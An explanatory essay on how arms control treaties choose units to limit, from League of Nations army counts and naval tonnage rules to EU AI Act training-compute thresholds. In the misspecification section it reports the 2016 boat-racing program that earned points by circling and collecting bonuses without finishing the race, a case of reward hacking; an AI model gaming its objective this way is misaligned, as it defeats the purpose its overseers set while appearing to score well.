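# Choosing and Defining What to Limit: Arms Control and AI Thresholds

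## What can an agreement limit, and what makes a good unit?

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave roughly that definition in 1961, and it covers far more than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including demilitarised zones, bans on chemical and biological weapons, and terms that victors imposed on the losers of wars. An arms control agreement has to name a regulated quantity, which is something the parties can count, measure or at least judge. Lawmakers now have to choose one for artificial intelligence, and European and American rules mostly use the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

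The choice is hard because the danger itself can rarely be measured in units. Governments fear a surprise attack, the killing of whole populations or, with AI, systems that their makers can no longer control. In 1926 a military committee of the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, tried to define "armaments" before anyone limited them. According to TIME's lighthearted report, *The League of Nations Weasel Words*, the Dutch thought that fogs, pigs and horses could become armaments in some circumstances, the French proposed birth rates and farm machinery, and the Swedes added favourable ocean currents. Such things can matter in war, since a country with many young men and good farms can fight for longer, but a treaty cannot limit fog. TIME reported that the committee wrote a circular definition of armaments and a second, very long definition of "potentials of war",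 which included the pigs and the birth rates.

Negotiators who want a workable rule therefore look for a proxy, a quantity that tracks the danger but is easier to observe. Much of arms control has relied on such proxies.

### Numbers, time, money, performance, purpose

In September 1929 Viscount Cecil, speaking for Britain, put a resolution to a committee of the League of Nations Assembly that set out ways to limit armies, navies and air forces. A state could limit the size of a force, the length of its training, or both. It could limit weapons and equipment directly, by capping the number of guns, aircraft and so on, indirectly, by capping the budget for them, or in both ways. An international authority would watch and report. Cecil cared most about limiting weapons and equipment, because he thought machines were coming to matter more than soldiers in deciding wars.

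The resolution ran into trouble over the period of training. *Limitation Proposed By Lord Cecil*, a newspaper report from Geneva, described a stir among countries with conscription. The choice of unit determined which country would have to disarm. A cap on training time would affect a conscript army's trained reserves, which a cap on serving soldiers leaves alone, and France did not want the question of reserves reopened. The Spectator's *Lord Cecil and Disarmament* (1929) reported that Cecil formally gave way after three days of debate, and the committee adopted a deliberately vague text in place of his. According to the article, some delegates voted for it to end the discussion of reserves, while others believed they had only postponed it.

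Cecil's options cover numbers, duration and money. Other rules limit performance. In 1991, for instance, the United States restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Others limit purpose or use. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so the same chemical may be lawful in one factory and a violation in another. Purpose limits exist because, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes, almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states want to curb the military ones without losing the others. To enforce a purpose limit, an inspector has to judge intention rather than just count items.

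### Ceilings and triggers

A ceiling is a level that a party may not exceed. A trigger is a level above which duties begin, such as notifying someone, running tests or applying for a licence. The same number can serve as either, but a ceiling needs a more accurate proxy for danger. A ceiling set at the wrong level forbids harmless activity outright or allows dangerous activity, while a trigger set at the wrong level causes some unnecessary paperwork and testing or misses some cases.

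Most AI thresholds in law are triggers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer may train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, but the law then presumes that the model may pose risks to society at large, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using the threshold this way, as an "initial filter" that picks out models for scrutiny. They argue that the operation count alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer has to adopt, because it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. If the 10^25 threshold covers some harmless models, that is a tolerable fault in a trigger but would be a serious one in a ceiling, which would prohibit training them.

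In practice, a trigger can work as a ceiling. An export threshold is formally a trigger, since exports above it require a licence application. But if officials refuse every application, buyers abroad cannot get anything above the threshold.

### Five tests for a unit

Heim and Koessler list the features that make a metric useful to a regulator, and researchers who study treaty inspections add a concern that matters most between rivals. Together, these give five tests for a good unit.

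1. The unit tracks the danger: more of it means, at least roughly, more of what the parties fear.
2. The other side can check it.
3. The parties can apply it in time, before the weapon is in place or the model is in use.
4. It is hard to substitute around. A party that gives up the counted thing cannot easily get the same danger from something uncounted.
5. Checking it reveals tolerably little about anything else.

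These criteria conflict. Testing what an AI model can do measures the danger more directly than counting operations does, but nobody can run the test until the model exists. Heim and Koessler rule out such tests as a first filter partly for that reason.

The sharpest conflict is between the second test and the fifth. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of it. One state may try to arm in secret while another watches. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it has not yet succeeded the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*. With the notation slightly simplified, a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

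δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what the arming state would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is what a cheating state stands to lose, which is the benefits of the deal weighted by the chance that the other side finds out. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspections help by raising *τ*, but they may also show the inspectors where a base is weak or what else a state owns, and so improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war. Under some conditions no degree of openness satisfies both sides, so they make no deal.

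A unit that outsiders can observe without entering the country avoids much of this problem. Coe and Vaynman find that the most successful limits between the world wars covered only the construction of capital ships (the largest warships), which states could verify through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. Iraq after the Gulf War is their contrasting case. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although by then it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

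Earlier scholars blamed failed negotiations more on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object because inspections strict enough to satisfy them are usually too revealing to accept. Their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but three is still a small number of cases. Vaynman's later book suggests that what counts as "tolerably little" may vary. She argues that states accept intrusive monitoring more readily when political upheaval in a rival country has made them unsure of its intentions, as happened before the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1987.

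### How a proxy comes apart from its purpose

A unit can pass the first test when an agreement is signed and fail it years later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The program got a higher score by driving in circles and collecting the same bonus items repeatedly, though it crashed into other boats and never finished the course.

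A legal rule can cover more conduct than its purpose requires, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer called overinclusive, or leave out conduct that its purpose requires it to cover, which he called underinclusive. H. L. A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park is the standard example. If the aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. Schauer pointed out that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

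The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left a loophole in its ban on placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent a missile along an orbital path but brought it down on its target before it completed a circuit. On the usual reading, an object is in orbit only once it has completed a full circuit, so the system did not break the treaty, even though it could approach the United States outside the coverage of American early-warning radar. The Americans extended their warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that explicitly covered fractional orbital missiles.

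The American computer controls were worded clearly enough, but the technology changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the limit rose from 195 million operations per second as ordinary machines overtook it. It was raised to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000 alone, the last time to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s engineers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The rule now blocked sales of machines that foreigners could buy elsewhere, and it did not cover the clusters. It had failed the fourth test, and raising the limit could not fix that. Controls of this type nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

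A proxy can also become less accurate because people make it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this law to tests of AI systems and objects to the usual remedy of replacing each compromised test with a better one. It argues that overseers need ways to notice when their own measurement tools are losing accuracy.

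*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the proxy periodically and amending it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on purpose clauses and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. Amending an agreement between rival states is also difficult because it usually needs the consent of the side that the old wording favours.

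### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Developers begin with a large main run, called pre-training, and follow it with post-training. Post-training can use reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a rate, like litres per minute. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

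Chips seldom reach their peak in practice, so an estimate has to allow for idle capacity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accompany the AI Act, and in their annex the European Commission gives this formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved × time

One of its worked examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip averaged 50% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model trains on. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by this method. The Commission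 accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%.

Having two routes helps with the second test, because an inspector can compare the answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list this comparison as one way to verify a declared figure. They are less comfortable about the first test because, they write, the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened as developers get more out of inference compute and data generated by other models. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and would not expect it to mark a fixed level of ability over the years.

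The formula multiplies an equipment count by a duration. At the Commission's 50% utilization rate, 10,000 H100s reach the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, and 1,000 of them reach it in about 234. A limit on the product therefore lets a developer use more chips if it runs them for fewer days. A rival could also count the chips more easily than it could check how long and how hard they ran, which is largely a matter of records that their owner keeps. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification for AI might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on such hardware. Armies had posed a similar problem, since a state can keep many men for a short time or fewer men for longer. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) therefore capped "average daily effectives", a figure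 that combines the number of soldiers with their days of service.

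## How do you limit an army: by men, by time served or by money?

The League's Preparatory Commission spent four and a half years on a draft convention, adopted in December 1930, and left almost every table in it blank. The commission had to settle what each country would count, and a full disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, would then negotiate the amounts. Twenty-seven countries took part in the commission's last session, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not League members. The participants needed units that would fit long-service volunteers, conscripts and part-time militias, as well as their weapons.

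### Days of duty

Article 3 of the League of Nations draft gave the formula for the unit:

average daily effectives = days of duty performed in the year ÷ days in the year

A soldier who serves all year counts as one. A reservist who comes back for three weeks of training counts as 21/365, or about 0.06.

Suppose one country keeps 200,000 men in service for twelve months, while another calls up 400,000 men for six months each, half of them at a time. Both armies average 200,000. But the second trains 400,000 men a year and the first only 200,000. If each year brings new recruits, after ten years the first country has 2 million trained men and the second has 4 million, though they have had less practice. In general,

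men trained per year = average effectives × 12 ÷ months of service

so a ceiling on the average does not limit how many men pass through the barracks.

The draft also limited how long conscripts could serve. Articles 5 to 9, which applied only to conscripts, set a maximum period of service for each country and an overall maximum that no country could exceed. Article 7 counted all the service a man legally owed, so a government could not shorten the first term and make up the difference with refresher courses. Article 8 let a country lengthen service if a fall in births left it short of men, provided it told the others and gave its reasons. This mattered because the small generation born during the First World War would reach military age in the mid-1930s.

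By the formula above, shortening service while keeping the average the same means training more men. The maximum period of service therefore limited how well each conscript could be trained, and gave a government that wanted a full-sized army a reason to train more conscripts.

Short-service armies also depend on experienced men to teach and lead the recruits. The draft had separate columns for officers and for other soldiers who had completed at least *x* months. The commission set *x* at the longest conscript term in force in any party's land army when the convention was signed. If that term were eighteen months, a country whose conscripts served for twelve could keep some of them for another five months without using up its allowance of long-serving men. It would only have to publish their number. Germany proposed using each country's own legal term as the dividing line, which would have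 prevented this. France refused any specific limit on professional soldiers in armies and air forces unless navies accepted a similar one.

A government could also get around a limit by moving soldiers into another uniformed service. Article 4 therefore covered police, gendarmes, customs officers, forest guards and any similar body whose officers, training, weapons and equipment meant it could be used for military purposes without mobilisation. This test required judgement, and the commission left the conference to decide how to apply it.

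In the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), Britain tried to define more precisely which police forces counted towards the limit on an army. A police force would count if it had at least one of the following: weapons heavier than individual arms, military training beyond drill and the use of those arms, or enough transport, signalling or engineering equipment for tactical operations. A permanent commission would rule on doubtful cases by looking at further signs, such as whether the men lived in barracks or trained in groups of a hundred or more.

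### What counts as a day?

The 1930 draft did not define a day's duty. Governments interpreted "effectives" in three ways when they sent in their figures for the conference, according to the League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee on the Definitions* (1932). France and Belgium were among those that gave the strength their laws allowed, as if every conscript served his full term and nobody fell ill. Germany and Spain gave the strength in their budgets. Britain and the United States gave the number of men on the rolls. Italy's figures for actual strength left out days of leave, sickness and travel, which the British and American figures included.

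France argued that a state could not accept a ceiling by treaty and keep a national law that allowed it to go higher. Legal strength, the number of men the law allows, is also easy for a foreigner to check because the law is public. Actual strength is a better measure of the existing army, but a rival would need access to the army's rolls to confirm it.

Part-time soldiers made the comparison even harder. Britain counted six Territorial Army drills as one day's duty, the United States counted eight hours of National Guard training, and India counted four hours for its auxiliary force. France included pupils at military schools in its total, while Britain excluded its cadets because they were not liable for service. Switzerland's militia had no permanent units, and at some times of the year nobody was serving, so the Swiss expert objected that an average gave a false idea of the army.

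The British text of 1933 settled several of these points. It used actual strength and counted every day of continuous service, then deducted 5% for men in hospital, on leave or discharged early. A country with more absences could deduct more if it explained its calculation. Six hours of part-time training counted as one day. But no formula could resolve the Swiss objection, because most of a militia's strength is in men who are at home.

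### The men who had gone home

Conscript armies posed the same difficulty on a larger scale. Article 3 excludes a trained man who has finished his service until the army recalls him, yet he may be fighting within weeks of a war starting. The League of Nations report that accompanied the 1930 draft describes repeated arguments over this omission. Some delegations thought that a convention without limits on trained reserves would be seriously flawed. Germany's delegate entered a reservation against the whole chapter on effectives because he considered reserves the main part of a conscript country's army in wartime.

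Britain and the United States also objected at first, but gave way in the spring of 1929. Before the commission adjourned that May, the German delegate dissociated himself from its programme and left responsibility for it to the majority. Cecil's resolution that September did not change the result.

Germany was already under a much stricter rule. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and required ordinary soldiers to enlist for twelve years. The long enlistment was meant to stop Germany from building up a reserve of trained men. An army of 100,000 that keeps every man for twelve years trains only about 8,300 recruits a year, plus replacements for those who leave early, while an army of the same size made up of twelve-month conscripts trains 100,000.

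The Versailles treaty set a minimum period of service, while the 1930 draft set a maximum. A minimum keeps the reserve small but produces very experienced soldiers, who can train and lead a much larger army if the limits ever lapse. A maximum produces a larger reserve of less experienced soldiers. The draft's separate limits on officers and long-serving men dealt with part of the danger that Versailles had created.

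Article 53 of the draft left earlier treaty limits in force, and Germany entered a reservation to that too. It could have been held to 100,000 men with almost no reserve, while its neighbours' reserves went uncounted. There was a practical case for leaving reserves out, although doing so preserved the inequality Germany complained about. A government can send serving soldiers home but cannot undo the training of former conscripts, so a limit on reserves could take effect only slowly, through smaller intakes in later years.

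To address the inequality, Britain proposed a convention in 1933 that would have allowed Germany an average of 200,000 men, the same as France, Italy and Poland could keep at home. France could have kept another 200,000 overseas. Most soldiers in continental Europe, including volunteers, would have served a total of no more than eight months, or twelve in special cases. Under these limits, Germany could have trained up to 300,000 men a year with eight-month service, about 36 times its previous annual intake, although its ceiling would only have doubled. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the convention never came into force.

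### Limiting weapons by what they cost

The 1930 draft limited warships by tonnage as well as by spending. For guns, tanks and other land weapons, Article 10 limited only what each country could spend in a year on buying, making and maintaining them. The commission voted 16 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to adopt the principle of limiting spending. A proposal to limit land weapons directly tied 9 to 9, with 7 abstentions, and a proposal to combine the two methods lost 9 to 11, with 5 abstentions.

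Limiting money was attractive partly because spending is easier to check than weapons. Rifles and field guns are numerous and easy to hide, so counting them would mean sending inspectors into depots, whereas governments already keep accounts of their spending. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), written by budget and military experts for the disarmament conference, concluded that checking spending would rarely require an investigation inside a country. The experts thought that audited accounts and some further details, none of them secret, would be enough to check the total.

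A spending limit also covers weapons that nobody thought to list. In July 1932 the conference had asked for a system that would stop states from offsetting disarmament by adding to or improving the weapons they were still allowed. But a limit on annual spending does little about weapons already in store. A country with full arsenals could stay well within the limit and remain better armed than a neighbour starting from nothing.

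The experts first defined military spending as the cost of creating, maintaining and training armed forces in peacetime, including militarised police, and of measures directly connected with mobilisation. This definition was not precise enough for a treaty, so they added a detailed list of items, including subsidies to arms manufacturers and grants to sports associations and shooting clubs for military training. Ordinary military pensions were to be published but not limited. The experts admitted that the line between military and general spending was partly arbitrary. Their German member, Worbs, complained that some important spending could not be separated from a country's general capacity for war, and that states would therefore decide for themselves whether to report it.

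They concluded that nobody could compare two countries' armaments by comparing their budgets, partly because of exchange rates. In the report's hypothetical example, Britain spent £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in each of two successive years around the time Britain left the gold standard in 1931. Prices inside both countries barely moved, so each could buy about as much in the second year as in the first. But British spending fell by 26.5% when converted into francs, and French spending rose by 38.6% when converted into pounds.

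Military forces also pay very different prices for similar things. A professional army usually costs more than a conscript army of the same size because it has to attract volunteers. Cutting conscript service can raise costs if the army then has to hire civilians for office work and professionals as instructors. Two British torpedo boats from the Portsmouth dockyard cost about £226 a ton, while two from the private firm Vickers cost about £200. A less industrial country has to pay for large stocks of weapons, yet may be no stronger than a country whose industry can make them quickly when needed.

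Comparing one country's budgets over several years was more promising, but the experts warned that spending and the stock of weapons could still move in opposite directions. A country that has just finished building a fortress may buy artillery for it and still spend less than the year before. A country that has run down its stocks may spend more to replace some of them and still end up with fewer weapons. The Italian member, Barberis, thought his colleagues were too pessimistic about comparisons between countries. He believed a rough comparison was possible where currencies were stable and the armies had similar organisation and living standards.

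These findings still allowed a separate limit for each country, based on its own past spending, but made the levels hard to justify because twice the budget does not necessarily buy twice the force.

A more immediate problem for Article 10 was that existing accounts did not separate out spending on land or naval weapons well enough for anyone to supervise a limit. The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) records that the full commission of delegates on military spending reached this conclusion unanimously. Nor could the accounts be used to divide the totals reliably between army, navy and air force. The principle adopted by 16 votes to 3 could be applied, at best, to total military spending.

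Eighteen delegations, including France and Poland, wanted to limit total military spending immediately. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of published accounts first, and Japan also thought the technical conditions were not yet in place. Britain reserved its opinion. The doubters pointed to unstable currencies and to accounts that were up to nineteen years late in some countries. Supporters replied that an international body could adjust the limits for inflation, and that France and Belgium had promised to publish their accounts on time. Under the proposed timetable, each state would still have had fourteen months after its financial year ended to produce the figures, so a country that overspent early in one year might not be found out for about two years.

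### How many soldiers were there in Central Europe?

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. In the east, the talks covered East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The negotiators used a simpler unit than average daily effectives, but they could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact already had.

The CIA (1973) put the Pact's ground forces at 927,000 men. In 1976 the Pact presented its own figure, about 805,000. American estimates kept rising. The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) gives 992,000 ground troops on 1 January 1983 and another 246,000 in the air forces, including national air defence.

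The disagreement mattered because the two alliances had accepted in principle that each should cut its ground troops to 700,000. The Pact would have had to remove about 105,000 men by its own count and 292,000 by the American count of 1983.

Eastern negotiators said that their totals were complete and that the West was counting too many people. Western governments believed that the Pact was leaving soldiers out. The totals could change with the definition used. Apart from naval personnel, the Americans counted all uniformed servicemen on active duty whose names were on a unit's roster, whether or not they were available on a given day. NATO's instructions for its own data excluded paramilitary forces, which Article 4 of the 1930 draft would have included if they could fight without mobilisation. In 1973 American analysts moved East Germany's anti-aircraft missile troops from the ground total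 to the air total. That change alone reduced the count of East German ground forces by about 10,000.

The Americans also had to infer much of what they counted. They identified units and estimated how fully each was manned, putting Soviet motorised rifle divisions at 85% of wartime strength and tank divisions at 90%. For the 1983 estimate, analysts cut their figure for Soviet divisions by 11,800 men because new evidence showed that some divisions had reorganised without adding as many men as assumed. They then added about 9,100 after reassessing garrison offices and rear services, a category that now included military shops, officers' clubs, sports organisations and bands. The analysts warned that they might be counting some people twice and including some civilians.

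That warning gives the Eastern explanation some support. But the difference between the Pact's figure and the American estimate for 1983 was about 187,000, far more than any of these corrections. Without a detailed breakdown from the Pact, Western governments could not tell how much of the difference came from differing definitions and how much from missing soldiers. Hansard's *Warsaw pact central front forces* records a British defence minister, Archie Hamilton, telling Parliament in 1988 that the Pact still had not published proper data and that Britain was using its own estimates.

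In December 1985 the Western side offered to accept a small first withdrawal without agreed figures in return for inspections, but the two alliances still reached no agreement. The Pact finally published detailed figures for the whole of Europe in January 1989 and claimed that they showed "rough parity" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). An American official welcomed the publication but rejected the conclusion, objecting that the Pact had included American forces with missions outside Europe and the navies of both alliances (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*).

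The Vienna talks closed the following month. In 1990, Britain still estimated Pact ground forces at just over 1 million in a central area defined for later negotiations (Hansard, 1990). Those negotiations led that year to a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment.

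## How do you define a warship or a tank?

Warships are easier to limit by treaty than soldiers, who can be sent home as reservists. A navy has few warships, and each takes years to build. When the five main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, they took only three months to agree on figures. The treaty they signed in February 1922, printed in the British Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), paused battleship building for ten years and capped the total tonnage of two kinds of ship.

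| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had asked for 70% of the American and British figures because its planners thought it could not win in the western Pacific with less. It accepted 60% in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing.

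The treaty also limited individual ships. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre, the diameter of the barrel. A carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons, although each country could build two of up to 33,000, and its guns could not exceed 8 inches. No other warship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty also used these last two limits to define a new capital ship, which was any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded either of them.

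Below that border, the conference limited the size of each ship and its guns but not the number of ships or their total tonnage, because countries disagreed about cruisers and submarines. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, the medium-sized warships that patrolled trade routes, which was far more than the United States or Japan would accept. France led the opposition to a British proposal to ban submarines.

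### Tons without fuel

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. That weight changes by thousands of tons as the ship takes on and burns fuel, so the treaty needed a standard load. One option was to count a fixed share of the fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, such as half or two-thirds. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

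Suppose two countries each build a 10,000-ton cruiser, and one needs 2,500 tons of fuel while the other needs 1,000. If fuel counts toward the 10,000 tons, the long-range ship has 7,500 tons left for its hull, engines, armour and guns, and the short-range ship has 9,000. The negotiators addressed this by inventing "standard displacement", which is the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Both countries then have the full 10,000 tons for everything else. The long-range ship is still at some disadvantage, because its larger fuel tanks need a larger hull, which does count.

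The American cruiser *Pensacola*, completed in 1930, had a standard displacement of about 9,100 tons but weighed about 11,500 tons fully loaded. Most of the difference was fuel and feed water, which the treaty excluded from standard displacement.

Once every counted ton mattered, designers worked hard to save weight. American designers had put little effort into this before 1922, according to *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions*, a study for the US Navy (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005). Japanese designers made armour part of the load-bearing structure of the hull, while most navies bolted it on as dead weight. American shipyards used welding and aluminium and could earn bonuses for saving weight. The first eight American cruisers built under the treaty each came out about 1,000 tons lighter than it allowed, partly because the designers feared exceeding the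 limit and had left a large safety margin. The unused weight could have gone into armour.

According to Sims and colleagues, the Japanese cruiser *Kako* was designed to displace 7,100 tons but came out at about 9,500, which was still lawful. Nobody knows exactly what a ship weighs until it is finished, so a navy that designs right up to a limit risks breaking it by accident.

Designers also looked for useful weight that did not count toward the limit. A gun turret needs a counterweight behind the guns, and Sims and colleagues report that American designers used drinking water, thinking it might be exempt. The treaty text does not support this, because it expressly counts fresh water for the crew. Reserve feed water would have been exempt, and a reader's comment on the Naval Gazing article mentions that it was used to balance turrets.

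### Why cruisers grew to 10,000 tons

Before the First World War, the average cruiser displaced less than 5,000 tons and carried a few 6-inch guns. After 1922, the large navies began building cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, blamed the treaty for this change. It argued that European navies' experience of war did not justify such ships, but that every navy now needed them because they were the most powerful cruisers allowed and rivals had them.

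According to the article, these ships were a poor bargain. They were too slow to catch a 33-knot light cruiser and too weak to face battleships. A cruiser with the same number of 6-inch guns could fire two or three times as many shots a minute and might win at close range. Other types of ship then had to grow to cope with them. Carriers would need heavier guns or more speed, and destroyers were already getting bigger. The article concluded that a treaty meant to save money had raised naval spending "all along the line".

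The treaty is probably only partly to blame. Britain had already built the *Hawkins* class to hunt German raiders, and these ships displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. A visit by *Hawkins* so impressed the Japanese navy that it adopted the 8-inch gun before the treaty made that the limit. American designers had been working on 10,000-ton cruisers for two years and had concluded that nothing smaller was worth building for the Pacific. The negotiators based their limit on ships that navies already had or wanted. Sims and colleagues argue that this limit then became a minimum as well as a maximum, although France authorised three 7,250-ton cruisers in 1922.

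Without a quota for cruisers, a country that could not build another battleship could put its money into cruisers instead. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this outlet for the three largest navies by limiting total cruiser tonnage. It divided cruisers into heavy and light according to whether they carried guns larger than 6.1 inches. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances:

| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
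|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Britain got more light cruisers because it wanted many ships to patrol its empire. The United States had fewer overseas bases and needed bigger ships that could carry more fuel. The U.S. Naval Institute article complained that Britain could use light cruisers of 6,500 tons where the Americans needed 9,000, so the Americans would get fewer ships from the same allowance. Leaving fuel out of the tonnage count had reduced the disadvantage of sailing far from base but had not removed it.

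Because the new rule classed cruisers as light or heavy only by the size of their guns, Japan and the United States also built light cruisers as large as their heavy ones, with fifteen guns of about 6 inches each. The turret mountings on Japan's *Mogami* class could take 8-inch guns, and by 1940, after leaving the treaty system, Japan had replaced the smaller guns with them.

### Too small to be a carrier

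Under the 1922 definition, an aircraft carrier was a ship that displaced more than 10,000 tons, was designed exclusively to carry aircraft, and could launch and land them. Limits on the number and size of a carrier's guns stopped anyone from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier.

The treaty did not limit very small carriers. A flat-decked ship of 8,000 tons fell outside its definition of an aircraft carrier, so it did not count against the 81,000 tons of carriers that Japan could have. Japan designed the *Ryujo* to use this gap. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the original plan was for a ship of 8,000 tons with 24 aircraft. The navy then decided that so few aircraft would be of little use and added a second hangar on top of the first, which raised the capacity to 48. It kept the hull the same size, and the ship turned out to be weakly built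 and unstable. After the ship had been in service for a year, the navy removed two of its main guns and fitted larger bulges along the sides of the hull.

By then the London treaty had closed the gap. It redefined a carrier as any surface warship built solely to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). *Ryujo* was still under construction when the parties signed, so Japan ended up with a cramped ship that counted against its quota after all.

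This time the negotiators deliberately left a gap by keeping the word "exclusive" in the definition. A cruiser with a landing deck did not count as a carrier if it was also designed for another purpose, and a country could fit such decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The American navy considered but never built a ship with eight 6-inch guns at one end and a flight deck at the other. The U.S. Naval Institute article rated this design as the best all-round cruiser yet conceived.

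The League of Nations' 1930 draft convention used a stricter method for small and auxiliary ships. A warship of 600 to 2,000 tons was exempt from the limits only if it had none of four features: a gun above 6.1 inches, more than four guns above 3 inches, equipment for launching torpedoes, or a design speed above 20 knots. To exploit the exemption, a designer would have had to give up almost everything that made a small warship dangerous.

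### Designing to the limit and lying about it

Britain's *Kent* class, ordered in 1924, shows what it took to design a ship up to the limit without breaking it. The navy wanted eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 33 knots. The chief designer could fit these within 10,000 tons only by leaving off all the side armour. They compromised on 31.5 knots and a belt of armour one inch thick, and the ships came out at 9,750 tons. The limit worked as intended, because the navy had to give up something it wanted.

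Italy's *Zara* class carried the same number of 8-inch guns and had an armor belt almost six inches thick. Italy gave its displacement as 10,000 tons, but the ships displaced well over 11,000. In 1936, one of them, the *Gorizia*, docked at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. British engineers measured it there and concluded that it was well over the limit.

Without such an accident, this kind of fraud was hard to prove. The 1922 treaty provided for no inspections. For new capital ships and carriers, each country had to tell the others the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline). A naval architect can estimate a ship's weight from those dimensions. A foreign observer could check the length and beam by eye. The draught was harder to check because the declared figure was for a ship with full ammunition and stores but no fuel, and ships don't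 go to sea without fuel. The difference was also small, since an extra 1,000 tons adds only about 16 inches to the draught of a hull the size of *Pensacola*'s (570 feet by 65), assuming that the area at the waterline is 70% of the surrounding rectangle. *Naval Gazing* estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30%. It calls the *Mogami* class probably the worst violators but gives no figures.

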